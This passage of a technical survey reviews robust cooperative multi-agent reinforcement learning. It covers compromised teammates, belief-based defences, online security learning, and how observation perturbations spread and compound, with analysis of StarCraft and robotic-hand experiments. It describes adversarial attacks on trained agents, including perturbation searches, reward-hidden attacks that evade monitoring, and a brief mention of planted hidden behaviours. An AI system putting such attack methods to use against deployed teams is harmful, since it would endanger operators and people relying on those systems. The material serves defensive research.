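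They prove that both equilibria exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, agents use stationary policies and the set of types is compact. The equilibrium policies may have to be stochastic. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst-case adversary. This requires a finite set of types, each with a non-zero prior.

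The second theorem is weaker than it sounds because its proof relies on the belief converging to the true types, which can happen only if different types behave differently. If a compromised teammate retreats 10% of the time, as a sound one does, its behavior does not change the belief, and it can wait for a decisive moment to do harm. The theorem also applies only in the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total reward weight, and the belief may still be wrong during many of them.

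The algorithm also departs from the theorem, because applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how sound and compromised teammates would act, and an agent lacks access to their policies at deployment. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the types from the history. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, feeds the predicted belief into the policies. (MAPPO is a standard actor-critic method for training cooperative teams.) During training, the adversary's policy changes faster than the team's, so that it stays close to the response that harms the team most. They prove convergence to an *ex interim* equilibrium under assumptions from stochastic approximation theory, and say that a global guarantee with finite data remains an open problem.

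Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on the match-and-differ game, a food-collecting task called Level-Based Foraging and a StarCraft II battle with four units against three, training each team five times. Against a worst-case adversary, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward achievable under attack (50, 1.0 and 20 respectively) and matched a version that received the true types. Its reward, averaged over several kinds of attack, was 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% higher than the competing methods'.

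The most informative comparison was with EAR-MAPPO, which is EIR-MAPPO without the belief. In principle, EAR-MAPPO could do equally well, because a policy that receives the whole history can infer the belief from it. In StarCraft II, however, its units spread their fire over two enemies, while EIR-MAPPO's units concentrated on one. The separate belief therefore probably helps by making the right behaviour easier to learn.

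### An attacker whose aim is unknown

Li and colleagues assume that a compromised agent does as much harm as it can. This is not true of a robot with a worn wheel, or of an attacker that wants to steal one delivery without stopping the others. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that preparing only for the worst case can give poor results against such agents. In their model, each agent has a type, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its aim. An agent of type 0 maximises the team reward, an agent of type 1 minimises it, and an agent of any type in between maximises some other reward specific to that type. At most one agent, the victim, has a type other than 0.

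They measure a policy by its Bayesian regret, which is the average difference between what the best team could earn against each possible adversary and what the team actually earns, weighted by the prior. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium minimises this regret. Computing one for a continuum of types is infeasible, so Kazari and Dán group the adversaries by the harm they do to a reference team trained without attacks. The severity of an adversary ρ that controls victim *v* is

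$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\pi_0,\rho}}{V_{\max}-V^v_{\min}}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the reference team's policy, *V*<sub>max</sub> is its value without an attack and *V*ᵛ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest value that any adversary controlling *v* can cause. If these are 100 and 20, an attack that leaves the team with 60 has severity 0.5.

Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL, divides severity into *J* equal bands (they write *K*) and trains the team against the worst adversary in each band. No band is empty, because an adversary can mix the reference policy with the most harmful one in any proportion, and the value changes continuously between the two extremes. To find the worst adversary in a band, BATPAL minimises the current team's reward while keeping the reference team's reward within the band's limits. With five agents, at most one victim and four bands, the team has to distinguish 21 cases, including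 the absence of an attack. The number would rise steeply with more victims. Ten agents, up to three victims and four bands would give 8,441 cases.

One of their theorems limits the regret against any adversary in band *j* to

$$\frac{j}{J}\left(V_{\max}-V^v_{\min}\right)$$

if the states are observable and the team uses the best worst-case policy for that victim and band. They present this as an advantage over preparing only for the worst case, but the limit follows from the definition of severity. An adversary in band *j* costs the reference team at most this much, and no team can earn more than *V*<sub>max</sub>. The reference team, which has had no training against attacks, therefore satisfies the same bound. The theorem also concerns a policy for a known victim and band, whereas the trained team has to infer both.

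Another theorem states that adversaries from different bands must behave differently, which matters because a belief can only separate types that behave differently. With a discount factor of 0.99, a worst attack that causes a loss of 100 and four bands, the guaranteed minimum for the average difference is only 0.042, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average amount by which one action shifts the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses). At that minimum, shifting the odds from even to twenty to one would take about 70 actions on average. With two bands, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

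The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. Kazari and Dán tested it in four environments with three to ten agents, attacking each agent in turn for 50 episodes. These are the win rates in a StarCraft II battle with five units:

| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | Team trained for the known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Band 1 (mildest) | 66% | 49% | 58% | 96% |
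| Band 2 | 55% | 12% | 11% | 94% |
| Band 3 | 60% | 9% | 0% | 73% |
| Band 4 (most severe) | 70% | 7% | 0% | 73% |
| New attacker that minimises team reward | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
| New attacker that also tries to look normal | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |

BATPAL did far better than EIR-MAPPO under attack and no worse when there was no attack. Kazari and Dán conclude that it often has almost no regret against new attacks. The result for the attacker that only minimised team reward supports this, since BATPAL was three points from the team trained against that attacker. The gap was 31 points when the attacker also tried to look normal.

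In this battle the gap was also larger for mild attacks than for severe ones, as one would expect if severe attacks are easier to recognise. In Level-Based Foraging the gap was larger for severe attacks, so greater severity does not reliably make an attack easier to handle.

Removing the belief from BATPAL reduced its win rate against the new reward-minimising attacker from 72% to 33%. Replacing the belief with the true type during training reduced it to 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the type identifies only the severity of an attack, and two equally severe attacks may call for different responses. Li and colleagues had earlier found that a team with the true types did as well as one with beliefs, but the adversaries in that study all had the same aim.

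EIR-MAPPO also scored lower in this test than in its original paper, winning only 20% of battles even against an attacker trained specifically against it. The later test used a different map and more units, and Kazari and Dán ran EIR-MAPPO themselves, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Still, the low scores mean that near-optimal results with four agents are weak evidence about larger teams.

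### Learning while the attack is under way

The methods so far train the team before deployment, using attacks that the designer simulates. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that learns while some of its members are already Byzantine. A central controller sees the full state and announces a joint action. The Byzantine members form a hidden coalition, which sees the announcement and may replace its own members' actions. The controller observes the reward and the next state, but never learns which agents are compromised or what they did. The coalition stays the same for all *T* episodes (*K* in the paper).

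The controller does not need to identify which of the billions of possible coalitions it faces, because it has to learn only about outcomes. For each state and announced action, the coalition can bring about a set of outcomes, and it can choose from this set independently at every step. Sun and Wang prove that the problem is therefore equivalent to a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks each outcome distribution from a set.

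In this model, a deterministic policy is enough if the coalition sees the team's announced action before choosing a replacement, because randomising cannot hide an action the coalition has already seen. If the coalition must choose before seeing the action, the team may need to randomise. In the model of Li and colleagues, the adversary and the team act simultaneously, which is consistent with their finding that equilibrium policies may have to be random.

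Let *W*(π) be the expected reward of policy π against the worst behaviour of the actual coalition, *v*\* the highest value of *W* that any policy can reach and *m<sub>t</sub>* the expected reward in episode *t* against what the coalition really does. Sun and Wang's measure of success is the security regret, which splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v^*-W(\pi_t)\right)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v^*-m_t\right)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t-W(\pi_t)\right)$$

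The first sum on the right is the return regret, which reflects rewards the team actually received. The second, *D<sub>T</sub>*, measures how much worse the coalition could have behaved. It is never negative, and the team cannot observe it.

Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can keep the security regret low against every possible coalition. In a simple example, agent 1 goes left or right, and agent 2 is compromised. The team earns 1 whenever agent 2 behaves harmlessly. If agent 2 attacks, the team still earns 1 on the safe side but nothing on the other. The safe side is left in one version of the game and right in the other. If agent 2 behaves harmlessly in every episode, the team always earns 1 and never learns which side is safe. In at least one version, it will therefore be on the wrong side at least half the time, so its security regret there is at least *T*/2, even though its return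 regret is zero.

The result holds even if the team knows that agent 2 is compromised. Good performance during an attack is therefore no evidence that a team is secure, because the attacker may be holding back.

For their own learning method, Sun and Wang prove the upper bound

$$\mathbb E[\text{security regret}]\le 114\,H^2S\sqrt{AT\Lambda}+\mathbb E[D_T]$$

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of joint actions and Λ a logarithmic factor. If the coalition always does its worst, *D<sub>T</sub>* is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*. A team thus learns security best from an attacker that never holds back. The bound is better by a factor of √*S* than the one Sun and Wang obtain by directly adapting an earlier general method.

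The bound describes how regret falls in the long run and is far too large to be of practical use. For two agents with two actions each, five states and ten steps per episode, it falls below the trivial limit of *H* per episode only after about 20 billion episodes. It also depends on √*A*, where *A* is the number of joint actions and grows exponentially with the number of agents. For 64 agents with two actions each, √*A* is about 4.3 billion, so large teams remain intractable even with the coalitions removed from the problem. Each episode also requires a nearly exact solution to an optimisation over policies, which Sun and Wang assume an oracle supplies. They do not give a polynomial-time method for finding it, and their main text has no experiments.

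### What a designer must know beforehand

The four approaches require different knowledge, and they fail in different ways when it is wrong.

| Work | Assumed in advance | Effect of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues | Upper limit *k* | No guarantee above *k*; unnecessary caution if *k* is too high |
| Li and colleagues | One attacker per episode, and a prior that gives every type some probability | Slow or impossible identification |
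| Kazari and Dán | At most one victim, and a prior over victims and severity | The same, and possibly the wrong response to an unfamiliar aim |
| Sun and Wang | A coalition that never changes; neither *k* nor a prior | No guarantee if the coalition changes between episodes |

An inaccurate prior does limited damage when the evidence is clear, unless the prior is exactly zero, in which case no amount of evidence can raise it. In the four-agent example, each retreat by teammate 2 multiplies by eight the odds that it is compromised, relative to nobody being compromised. Even if agent 1 starts with odds of one in a thousand, four retreats make compromise the more likely explanation.

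The results of Kazari and Dán also suggest that the prior need not be realistic. They train with a uniform prior over all types. With five agents and four bands, this prior gives only about a 5% chance of no attack, yet their team still won 98% of battles in which there was no attack.

An incorrect limit on the number of attackers is harder to fix. Suppose teammates 2 and 3 are compromised and retreat at every step, while agent 1 assumes that at most one teammate is compromised. Its belief moves towards 50% for each of them and assigns no probability to both being compromised, so it may rely on one to help against the other. Li and colleagues describe several attackers as a straightforward extension of their model. The definitions are easy to extend, but a complete belief for ten agents and up to three attackers has to cover 176 cases. A network that gives a separate probability for each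 teammate would avoid this growth, but training with one attacker at a time gives it no examples of two.

Sun and Wang's model requires neither *k* nor a prior because the team learns about the actual coalition. The team is unprotected while it learns, which may be acceptable in a warehouse simulation that can run indefinitely. A team of drones, however, cannot crash thousands of times to learn what an attacker can do. Where failures would cause serious damage, a limit *k* based on engineering knowledge, such as how many robots share a network connection, seems the safer assumption.

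### From altered actions to altered observations

All four models let the attacker choose the compromised agents' actions but not their observations. The inequality given earlier implies that worst-case guarantees against up to *k* Byzantine agents still hold when an equally informed adversary can alter only those agents' observations.

A game that has an equilibrium with Byzantine agents may have none when observations are altered instead. In the red-and-blue game, a single Byzantine agent can name the wrong colour every time, so the value is zero whatever its trained policy is, and every policy is trivially an equilibrium. With altered observations, the same game has no equilibrium, but the agent can guarantee 50 by guessing, so the Byzantine guarantee of zero is much lower than necessary.

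In the model of Li and colleagues, a compromised agent's own belief is irrelevant because the adversary overrides its policy. An agent with perturbed observations still acts on its belief, and false observations can make it suspect sound teammates. Their training teaches an agent to cope with compromised teammates but not how to act when its own observations are false, because its update contains the factor 1 − θⁱ, which is zero whenever that agent is compromised. EIR-MAPPO resisted altered observations even with a perturbation limit of 1.0, but this may have been because the three sound agents compensated for the perturbed one. That explanation would not apply if all four agents had false observations.

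Kazari and Dán's severity bands may suit small perturbations better. A slightly wrong observation often causes only a slightly harmful action, which belongs in a mild band, and the agents train against mild bands as well as the worst case. However, the paper's main experiments do not include altered observations, and its model allows only one compromised agent.

Sun and Wang's reduction fails for altered observations because the set of possible outcomes in a given state then depends on the team's policy. A Byzantine agent can take any of its actions regardless of its trained policy, but an adversary that alters observations can cause only the actions that the policy would take on some permitted false observation.

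This dependence also helps the team. The game with a safe and an unsafe side is impossible to learn because agent 2 never follows the team's instructions. If the attacker could only alter agent 2's observations, the team could tell agent 2 to try both actions regardless of what it sees, and would soon discover which side is safe. The designer can also calculate which actions a false observation within ε could cause, and methods that certify a fixed trained policy rely on such calculations.

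## How a perturbation reaches other agents and how harm grows with their number

An altered observation affects the rest of the team only when the perturbed agent acts on it, sends a message based on it or learns from it. The effect can then reach other agents by several routes, some within the same step and others over the many steps needed to cross a large network.

### The shared reward

Suppose two robots must lift a table together. The team earns 1 if both lift, −1 if only one lifts and 0 if neither does, so both should lift. An adversary alters agent 1's observations, which makes it wait with probability *p*. Agent 2's observations are accurate. The team's expected reward is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* if agent 2 lifts, and −(1 − *p*) = *p* − 1 if agent 2 waits.

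| *p* | Agent 2 lifts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

When *p* is below 2/3, the perturbation reduces agent 2's reward, but lifting is still its best choice. Above 2/3, agent 2 should wait, even though its own observations are unperturbed.

Agent 2 can make the switch only if it can estimate *p*. A policy trained with a reliable partner keeps lifting, and the team's reward falls to −1 at *p* = 1. If agent 2 knew *p* and responded correctly, the team would never get less than −1/3, and the worst adversary would mislead agent 1 two times in three rather than every time. Overestimating *p* can also lower the reward. If agent 2 waits because it believes *p* is 0.9 when agent 1 is unperturbed, the team gets −1 instead of 1.

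### The changed state

The shared reward does its harm immediately. The perturbed agent's action also changes the state, which its teammates observe accurately and respond to at the next step. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, split this kind of influence into two parts. A change in agent *i*'s state may affect agent *h*'s next state directly, as when a stalled vehicle blocks the one behind it. Alternatively, some agent *k* may react to the change, and its action may then affect *h*. Measuring every change by total variation distance, they prove that

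$$C_{h\leftarrow i}\;\le\;E^{s}_{h\leftarrow i}+\sum_k E^{a}_{h\leftarrow k}\,\Pi_{k\leftarrow i}$$

where *C* is the total influence of *i*'s state on *h*'s next state, *E*ˢ is the direct part with all actions fixed, *E*ᵃ is the effect of *k*'s action on *h*, and Π is the largest change in *k*'s action probabilities that a change in *i*'s state can cause.

In their example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action, so *E*ᵃ has its maximum value of 1. But if agent 1's action probabilities change by at most 0.05 when its state changes, its influence on agent 2 is also at most 0.05. The same limit applies when an adversary changes agent 1's observation but not its state. Training agents to react less to their observations therefore protects their teammates too. It does not protect agent 2 if agent 1 is Byzantine, because agent 1's influence can then be 1.

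The sum in the formula can also connect agents that have no direct link. If agent *k* observes agent *i* and *k*'s actions affect agent *h*, a change at *i* reaches *h* in one step.

### Neighbours' actions and messages as inputs

Some policies take other agents' actions as input. In mean-field actor-critic learning, the method that Zhou and Liu make more robust, each agent's policy and critic receive the average of its neighbours' actions. Each action in the average is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a 1 at the position of the chosen action.

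If one of *d* neighbours changes its action, one component of the average falls by 1/*d* and another rises by 1/*d*, for a total absolute change of 2/*d*. If *j* neighbours change their actions, the total is at most 2*j*/*d*. For example, if three of 20 neighbours retreat instead of attacking, the average shifts by 0.15 in each of two components, or 0.3 in total. The total is smaller when changes cancel out. If one neighbour switches from attack to retreat and another does the reverse, the average stays the same.

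A larger neighbourhood reduces the effect on each agent but exposes more agents to it. If every agent has *d* neighbours, one changed action shifts the neighbourhood averages of *d* agents by 2/*d* each, for a total of 2 whatever the value of *d*. Policies that respond gradually will barely react to a small shift, but those with a sharp threshold may react strongly. For example, if agents attack only when more than half of their neighbours do, and 51 of their 100 neighbours are attacking, one changed action is enough to stop them.

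The perturbation limit ε does not restrict this input. An unperturbed agent's average can shift by as much as 2 if all its neighbours change their actions. Zhou and Liu's training penalises changes of action caused by false states, but it holds the average action fixed when calculating the penalty and collects experience with accurate states. The agents therefore never train with an average that perturbed neighbours have distorted. The training protects them from this distortion only indirectly, because *j* is smaller if false states change fewer actions.

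Messages can do similar damage, and their content may be more misleading than a single action. A drone whose altimeter is wrong by half a metre might send the others a message that a landing site is occupied. ε limits the error in the altimeter reading, but the sender's network determines how large the resulting error in the message can be. If the receivers pass the message on, it also misleads agents that have no contact with the perturbed drone.

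### Learning from false data

During training, a false observation can do harm that outlasts the perturbation. If all agents share one policy network, an update based on one agent's false data changes every agent's behaviour. A shared critic spreads the harm less directly. If false inputs distort its estimates, those estimates distort the training of every actor that uses them.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) proposes an algorithm for large networks. Each agent's critic uses the states and actions of all agents within κ links, and each agent's policy update adds up the critics of those same agents. A false report can therefore affect critics up to κ links away and policies up to 2κ links away in a single round of training. If κ = 2 and the agents are arranged in a line, the report can affect the policies of nine agents, including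 the one that sent it. The agents stop communicating after training, but their policies keep any errors they learned.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) cites attacks that plant a hidden behaviour in one agent during training and rely on its interactions with teammates to spread the effect.

### Rivals

If agents have separate rewards, a perturbation may benefit some of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rival gains what the victim loses, so the total reward stays the same however badly the victim does. The rival can benefit without knowing about the perturbation. If it keeps learning, it may gain more over time, for example by discovering that the victim hesitates at junctions and going first.

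A perturbation to one agent can also harm its rivals. For example, two cars competing for the same gap both lose if a false observation causes a collision. Zhou and Liu's model allows for rivals, but each adversary's objective counts only the effect on its own agent. A test with rivals should therefore report each side's reward separately.

### How influence fades with distance

In a large network such as a city's traffic lights, most agents affect only their neighbours directly. Qu, Wierman and Li study a model in which an agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Its policy and its reward depend only on its own state and action. They prove an exponential decay property. Take two situations (*s*, *a*) and (*s*′, *a*′) that are identical for every agent within κ links of agent *i* but may differ beyond that. The action-values of agent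 *i* then satisfy

$$\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')\right|\;\le\;\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}$$

where r̄ is the largest possible reward. The reason is timing. A difference more than κ links away needs at least κ + 1 steps to reach agent *i*. Until then its rewards are unaffected, and discounting has reduced the weight of all later rewards by a factor of at least γ<sup>κ+1</sup>.

The theorem compares two starting situations, but the same argument applies when an adversary perturbs observations throughout the episode. If the nearest perturbed agent is *D* links away, its first wrong action can affect agent *i*'s state only after *D* + 1 steps, so agent *i* loses at most γ<sup>*D*+1</sup>r̄/(1 − γ). This limit holds for any number of perturbed agents, provided none is closer than *D*, so a designer can use it without knowing *m* if the attacker cannot reach some part of the network.

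The limit is often weak. It halves about every seven links with γ = 0.9, but only about every 69 links with γ = 0.99. If no two agents are more than 20 links apart, the limit at γ = 0.99 never falls below 81% of its largest possible value. Discounting also reduces only the weight of later harm, which may be just as severe when it arrives. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic in which each node chooses its own control measures. If a false reading leads one town to skip vaccination, the outbreak may reach a distant town months later at full strength.

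Qu, Wierman and Li prove faster decay, at a rate γμ per link, if the gap between the distribution of each agent's state and action and its long-run form shrinks by a factor μ < 1 per step. This helps against a brief disturbance, whose effect fades over time, but does not cover a lasting perturbation, which can change the long-run distribution itself.

Letting agents observe more of the network may help them coordinate, but it also makes the influence of a perturbation decay more slowly with distance. When policies read the states of agents up to κ<sub>π</sub> links away, a change can travel κ<sub>π</sub> + 1 links in one step, because an agent reacts to a distant state and its action then affects its neighbours. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives a decay factor of γ<sup>1/(κ<sub>π</sub>+1)</sup>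 per link. With γ = 0.9, raising κ<sub>π</sub> from 0 to 2 increases the distance over which influence halves from about seven links to about 20. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) finds the same faster spread in teams with safety constraints.

### When influence does not fade

The timing argument fails when the team's objective is its long-run average reward, because later rewards then count as much as early ones. In a line of agents where each copies the previous state of the agent on its left, a change at the left end travels along the whole line without weakening, and the last agent's reward changes as much as the first one's. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, show that an agent's influence is not guaranteed to decay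 with distance in this setting, which can encode hard combinatorial problems such as graph colouring.

They also give a condition under which it does hold. Let *C<sub>ij</sub>* be the largest change in agent *i*'s next-state distribution that a change in agent *j*'s current state can cause. (For *j* = *i*, the agent's own action may change too.) If these influences on each agent add up to at most ρ < 1, action-values depend on distant agents by at most r̄ρ<sup>κ+1</sup>/(1 − ρ). For example, an agent in a line is influenced by itself and two neighbours, so if each influence is 0.3, they add up to 0.9. An agent in a square grid has four neighbours, so its five influences would add up to 1.5 and the condition would fail. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) still uses this condition.

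The condition also limits lasting perturbations, and it makes the harm itself less likely with distance, which discounting alone does not do. Suppose the perturbed team and an unperturbed copy run side by side, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. The probability that an unperturbed agent's state differs between the two runs is at most ρ times the highest such probability in its neighbourhood one step earlier. The probability at *D* links from the nearest perturbed agent is therefore at most ρ<sup>*D*</sup>, however long the perturbation lasts. In the line with ρ = 0.9, this bound is 35% at ten links.

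The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Chakraborty and colleagues replace the sums with the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the influence matrix formed by the right-hand side of their inequality. In one of their examples, each agent influences its own next state with strength 0.6, and agent 1 influences agent 2 with the same strength, but agent 2 does not influence agent 1. The influences on agent 2 add up to 1.2, so the earlier condition fails, but the spectral radius is only 0.6 because no influence returns to agent 1. After ten steps, agent 1's initial state affects agent 2's state by at most 0.06.

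Their matrix also includes the policies' reactivity, which training can reduce. If agents sample their actions with a temperature τ, reactivity is at most proportional to 1/τ. A higher temperature makes the choice of action more even and therefore weakens the spread of perturbations, but it also moves the policies further from those that earn the most reward.

### Harm that is not the sum of its parts

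In a small team whose members all affect one another directly, distance does not protect agents from a perturbation, and the total harm depends on how the perturbed agents' errors combine. Zhu and colleagues study this in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, where a team maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure, the safety cost, below a limit. For example, a team of self-driving cars might earn reward for crossing a junction and incur safety cost for coming too close to another car.

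They compare the rise in expected cost when several agents change their actions together, Δ<sub>joint</sub>, with the rises Δ<sub>*i*</sub> when each agent does so alone:

$$\Delta_{\text{excess}}=\Delta_{\text{joint}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

The excess can be positive or negative. In the earlier example with two guards, deceiving one causes no loss and deceiving both causes a loss of 1, so the excess is 1. In the table-lifting game, making one robot wait lowers the reward from 1 to −1, a loss of 2. Making both wait lowers the reward from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. The separate losses add up to 4, so the excess is −3. An attacker that plans for each agent separately would underestimate the harm to the guards and overestimate the harm to the robots.

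Unperturbed agents can also compensate for their teammates' errors. For example, if one car drifts towards the next lane, the car there can move over slightly. Zhu and colleagues call this cooperative resistance. They prove that it is possible when the team is exactly at its safety limit and the unperturbed agents' actions can affect the cost. If a sufficiently small error then raises the cost, the unperturbed agents can change their actions to cancel the rise to a first approximation.

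The lemma shows that a remedy exists, but the agents may not find it. They act at the same time as the perturbed agent and usually see its error only afterwards, when a large error may be impossible to correct. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the agents will compensate, but they assume that the agents choose the best response within the safety limit, which a trained policy may not do. Their experiments support the argument only indirectly, by showing that their model of compensation predicted the direction in which the unperturbed agents next changed their actions better than a version without it. Compensation can also give an attacker an opportunity, and some attacks go on to perturb the teammates that respond.

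### Where the square of *m* comes from

Zhu and colleagues use two quantities to prove an upper bound on the harm that *m* perturbed agents can do in one step. *L* is the greatest sensitivity of any agent's policy, so a perturbation of size ε changes an agent's action probabilities by at most *L*ε in total variation distance. *B* is the largest change in expected safety cost that one agent can cause by changing its action, whatever the others do.

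The first factor of *m* comes from the policies. Each perturbed agent's action probabilities shift by at most *L*ε, so the joint probabilities shift by at most *mL*ε. The second comes from the cost. Changing the actions of all *m* agents, one after another, changes the expected cost by at most *mB*. The proof multiplies these two limits, with a factor of 2 because the absolute differences between two distributions add up to twice their total variation distance:

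$$2\,(mL\varepsilon)(mB)=2m^2\varepsilon LB$$

The published bound follows from the further assumption that

$$B\le c_{\text{ind}}\left(p_{\text{unsafe}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where *c*<sub>ind</sub> measures one agent's influence and *p*<sub>unsafe</sub> is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

The proof counts the number of agents twice, and the same assumptions give a tighter result. Start with accurate observations for everyone and introduce the false ones one agent at a time. Each replacement shifts only one agent's action probabilities, by at most *L*ε, and that agent's action can change the expected cost by at most *B*. Each replacement therefore raises the expected cost by at most *L*ε*B*, and all *m* together by at most

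$$m\varepsilon LB$$

This bound is linear in *m*. For three agents, it is one sixth of the published bound. It allows for errors that make each other worse, because *B* covers one agent's effect whatever actions the others take.

For a whole episode, Zhu and colleagues multiply the one-step bound by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma mL\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The second term accounts for the attacked team drifting into states it would not normally visit. It includes the policy shift *mL*ε again, so the episode bound contains a term in *m*³ε². That term is also unnecessary, because adding up the one-step harms of a *K*-step attack, as their appendix does, gives a result without it, even as *K* grows without limit. Combining this result with the linear one-step bound limits the harm over an episode to *m*ε*LB*/(1 − γ), where *B* takes its largest value over all states.

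Neither version of the bound limits actual costs much at typical discount factors. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.06, *L* and *c*<sub>ind</sub> are both 1, and the cost is at most 1 per step. The discounted cost of an episode then cannot exceed 100, but for a single perturbed agent the published bound allows an increase of about 15,500 and the linear one allows 600.

Zhu and colleagues infer from the *m*² in their bound that perturbing more agents may increase harm more than enlarging each perturbation. An upper bound cannot support this, because the actual harm may grow much more slowly. The linear bound also allows quadratic growth over a limited range. For example, if an accident requires any two agents to err at once, and each perturbed agent errs with a small probability *q*, the risk is roughly *q*² times the number of pairs, *m*(*m* − 1)/2. This risk grows with the square of *m* but stays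 below the linear bound.

### The measured costs

The experiments used an attack called MinMax. It chooses harmful actions for the perturbed agents jointly, on the assumption that their teammates will compensate, and then looks for small changes of observation that produce those actions. The MinMax-C version aims for the highest safety cost. In one task, six agents control parts of two robotic hands that must turn objects around. Zhu and colleagues perturbed one, two or three randomly chosen agents with ε = 0.06, in teams trained by four different methods. These are the increases in safety cost over the unperturbed team:

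| Training method | Cost without attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 |

Cost does not appear to grow quadratically with the number of perturbed agents for any algorithm in the table. Quadratic growth would make the increase for three agents nine times the increase for one, but the largest ratio is 3.2, for WCMASAC, whose increases are close to linear. For MACPO the ratio is 1.6, and the third agent adds almost nothing. The exact shape of each curve is uncertain because costs vary widely between episodes (the standard deviation for MACPO with three perturbed agents is 41.5).

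The task's cost measure may explain part of this. The team incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which one particular finger bends too far. Once that finger is out of range, further errors add nothing, which would flatten the curve. If one agent controls the finger, a random choice of *m* agents includes it with probability *m*/6, which alone would make the cost grow linearly. The cost also rose with the number of perturbed agents in a second task, in which six agents control the body of a running robot.

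Random noise sometimes raised the total cost about as much as the MinMax-C attack did. With three perturbed agents, MACPO's cost rose to 128.8 under noise and 129.8 under the attack, and HASAC-Lag's rose to 46.9 and 46.8. Noise had almost no effect on the other two methods. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, the reward stayed above its normal level under the attack but fell below it under noise, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have missed the attack.

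The experiments do not measure how much of the harm came from errors combining. The test of the joint choice of actions perturbed only one agent, so the improvement in that test cannot come from interaction between perturbed agents. For WCMASAC, the measured cost increase was 19.1, close to the 18.0 expected if the harms simply added up (three times the average increase for one agent). For MACPO, the measured increase was 63.7, below the 121.2 expected from the same calculation.

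Harm did not grow linearly with ε either. Against WCMASAC, the attack on two or three agents did the most harm at about ε = 0.06 and less at larger values. The worst possible attack cannot weaken as ε grows, because a larger limit permits every alteration that a smaller one does. The attack therefore failed to find the most harmful alterations at larger values of ε, and the measured harm underestimates what a better attack could do.

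## Experiments that perturb chosen agents and measure the whole team

Zhu and colleagues measured a safety cost, but most attack experiments on teams measure lost reward or lost games. They usually use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and a scripted program controls the enemy. Each agent sees only its unit's surroundings, and the team receives one shared reward for damage, kills and victory.

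### One altered unit in a team of five

In 2020, Lin and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of a cooperative team under attack. They used a battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, and trained one side's five agents with QMIX, a method in which each agent learns values for its own actions and a "mixing network" combines these into an estimate of the team's value. They then altered one Stalker's observations. The other four agents kept their trained policies and received accurate observations.

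The test has two steps. First, an attacking policy learns by reinforcement learning which action by the Stalker would cost the team most over the whole battle. A gradient search then looks for an altered observation that makes the Stalker choose that action. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. (One of the paper's tables gives 99.8% for the team without an attack.)

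To find out how much the choice of action matters, they also controlled the Stalker directly for 500 games under each of several rules:

| What the Stalker does | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Picks available actions at random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Picks the action that the mixing network rates worst | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Picks the action that its own network rates worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
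| Follows a policy trained to minimise team reward | 9.39 | 0% |
| Follows such a policy, but prefers actions that are easy to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

Random actions alone cause 84% of the largest loss of reward and almost all of the lost wins. A Stalker that acts at random contributes little, so its team is in effect fighting five enemies with four units. The drop to 0% therefore reflects how evenly matched the sides are as well as how strong the attack is.

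A Stalker's observation has 96 features, each between −1 and 1, and the most harmful attack changed them by an average total of 8.33, or about 0.09 per feature. The attack works on two features at a time, so some can change by much more than that.

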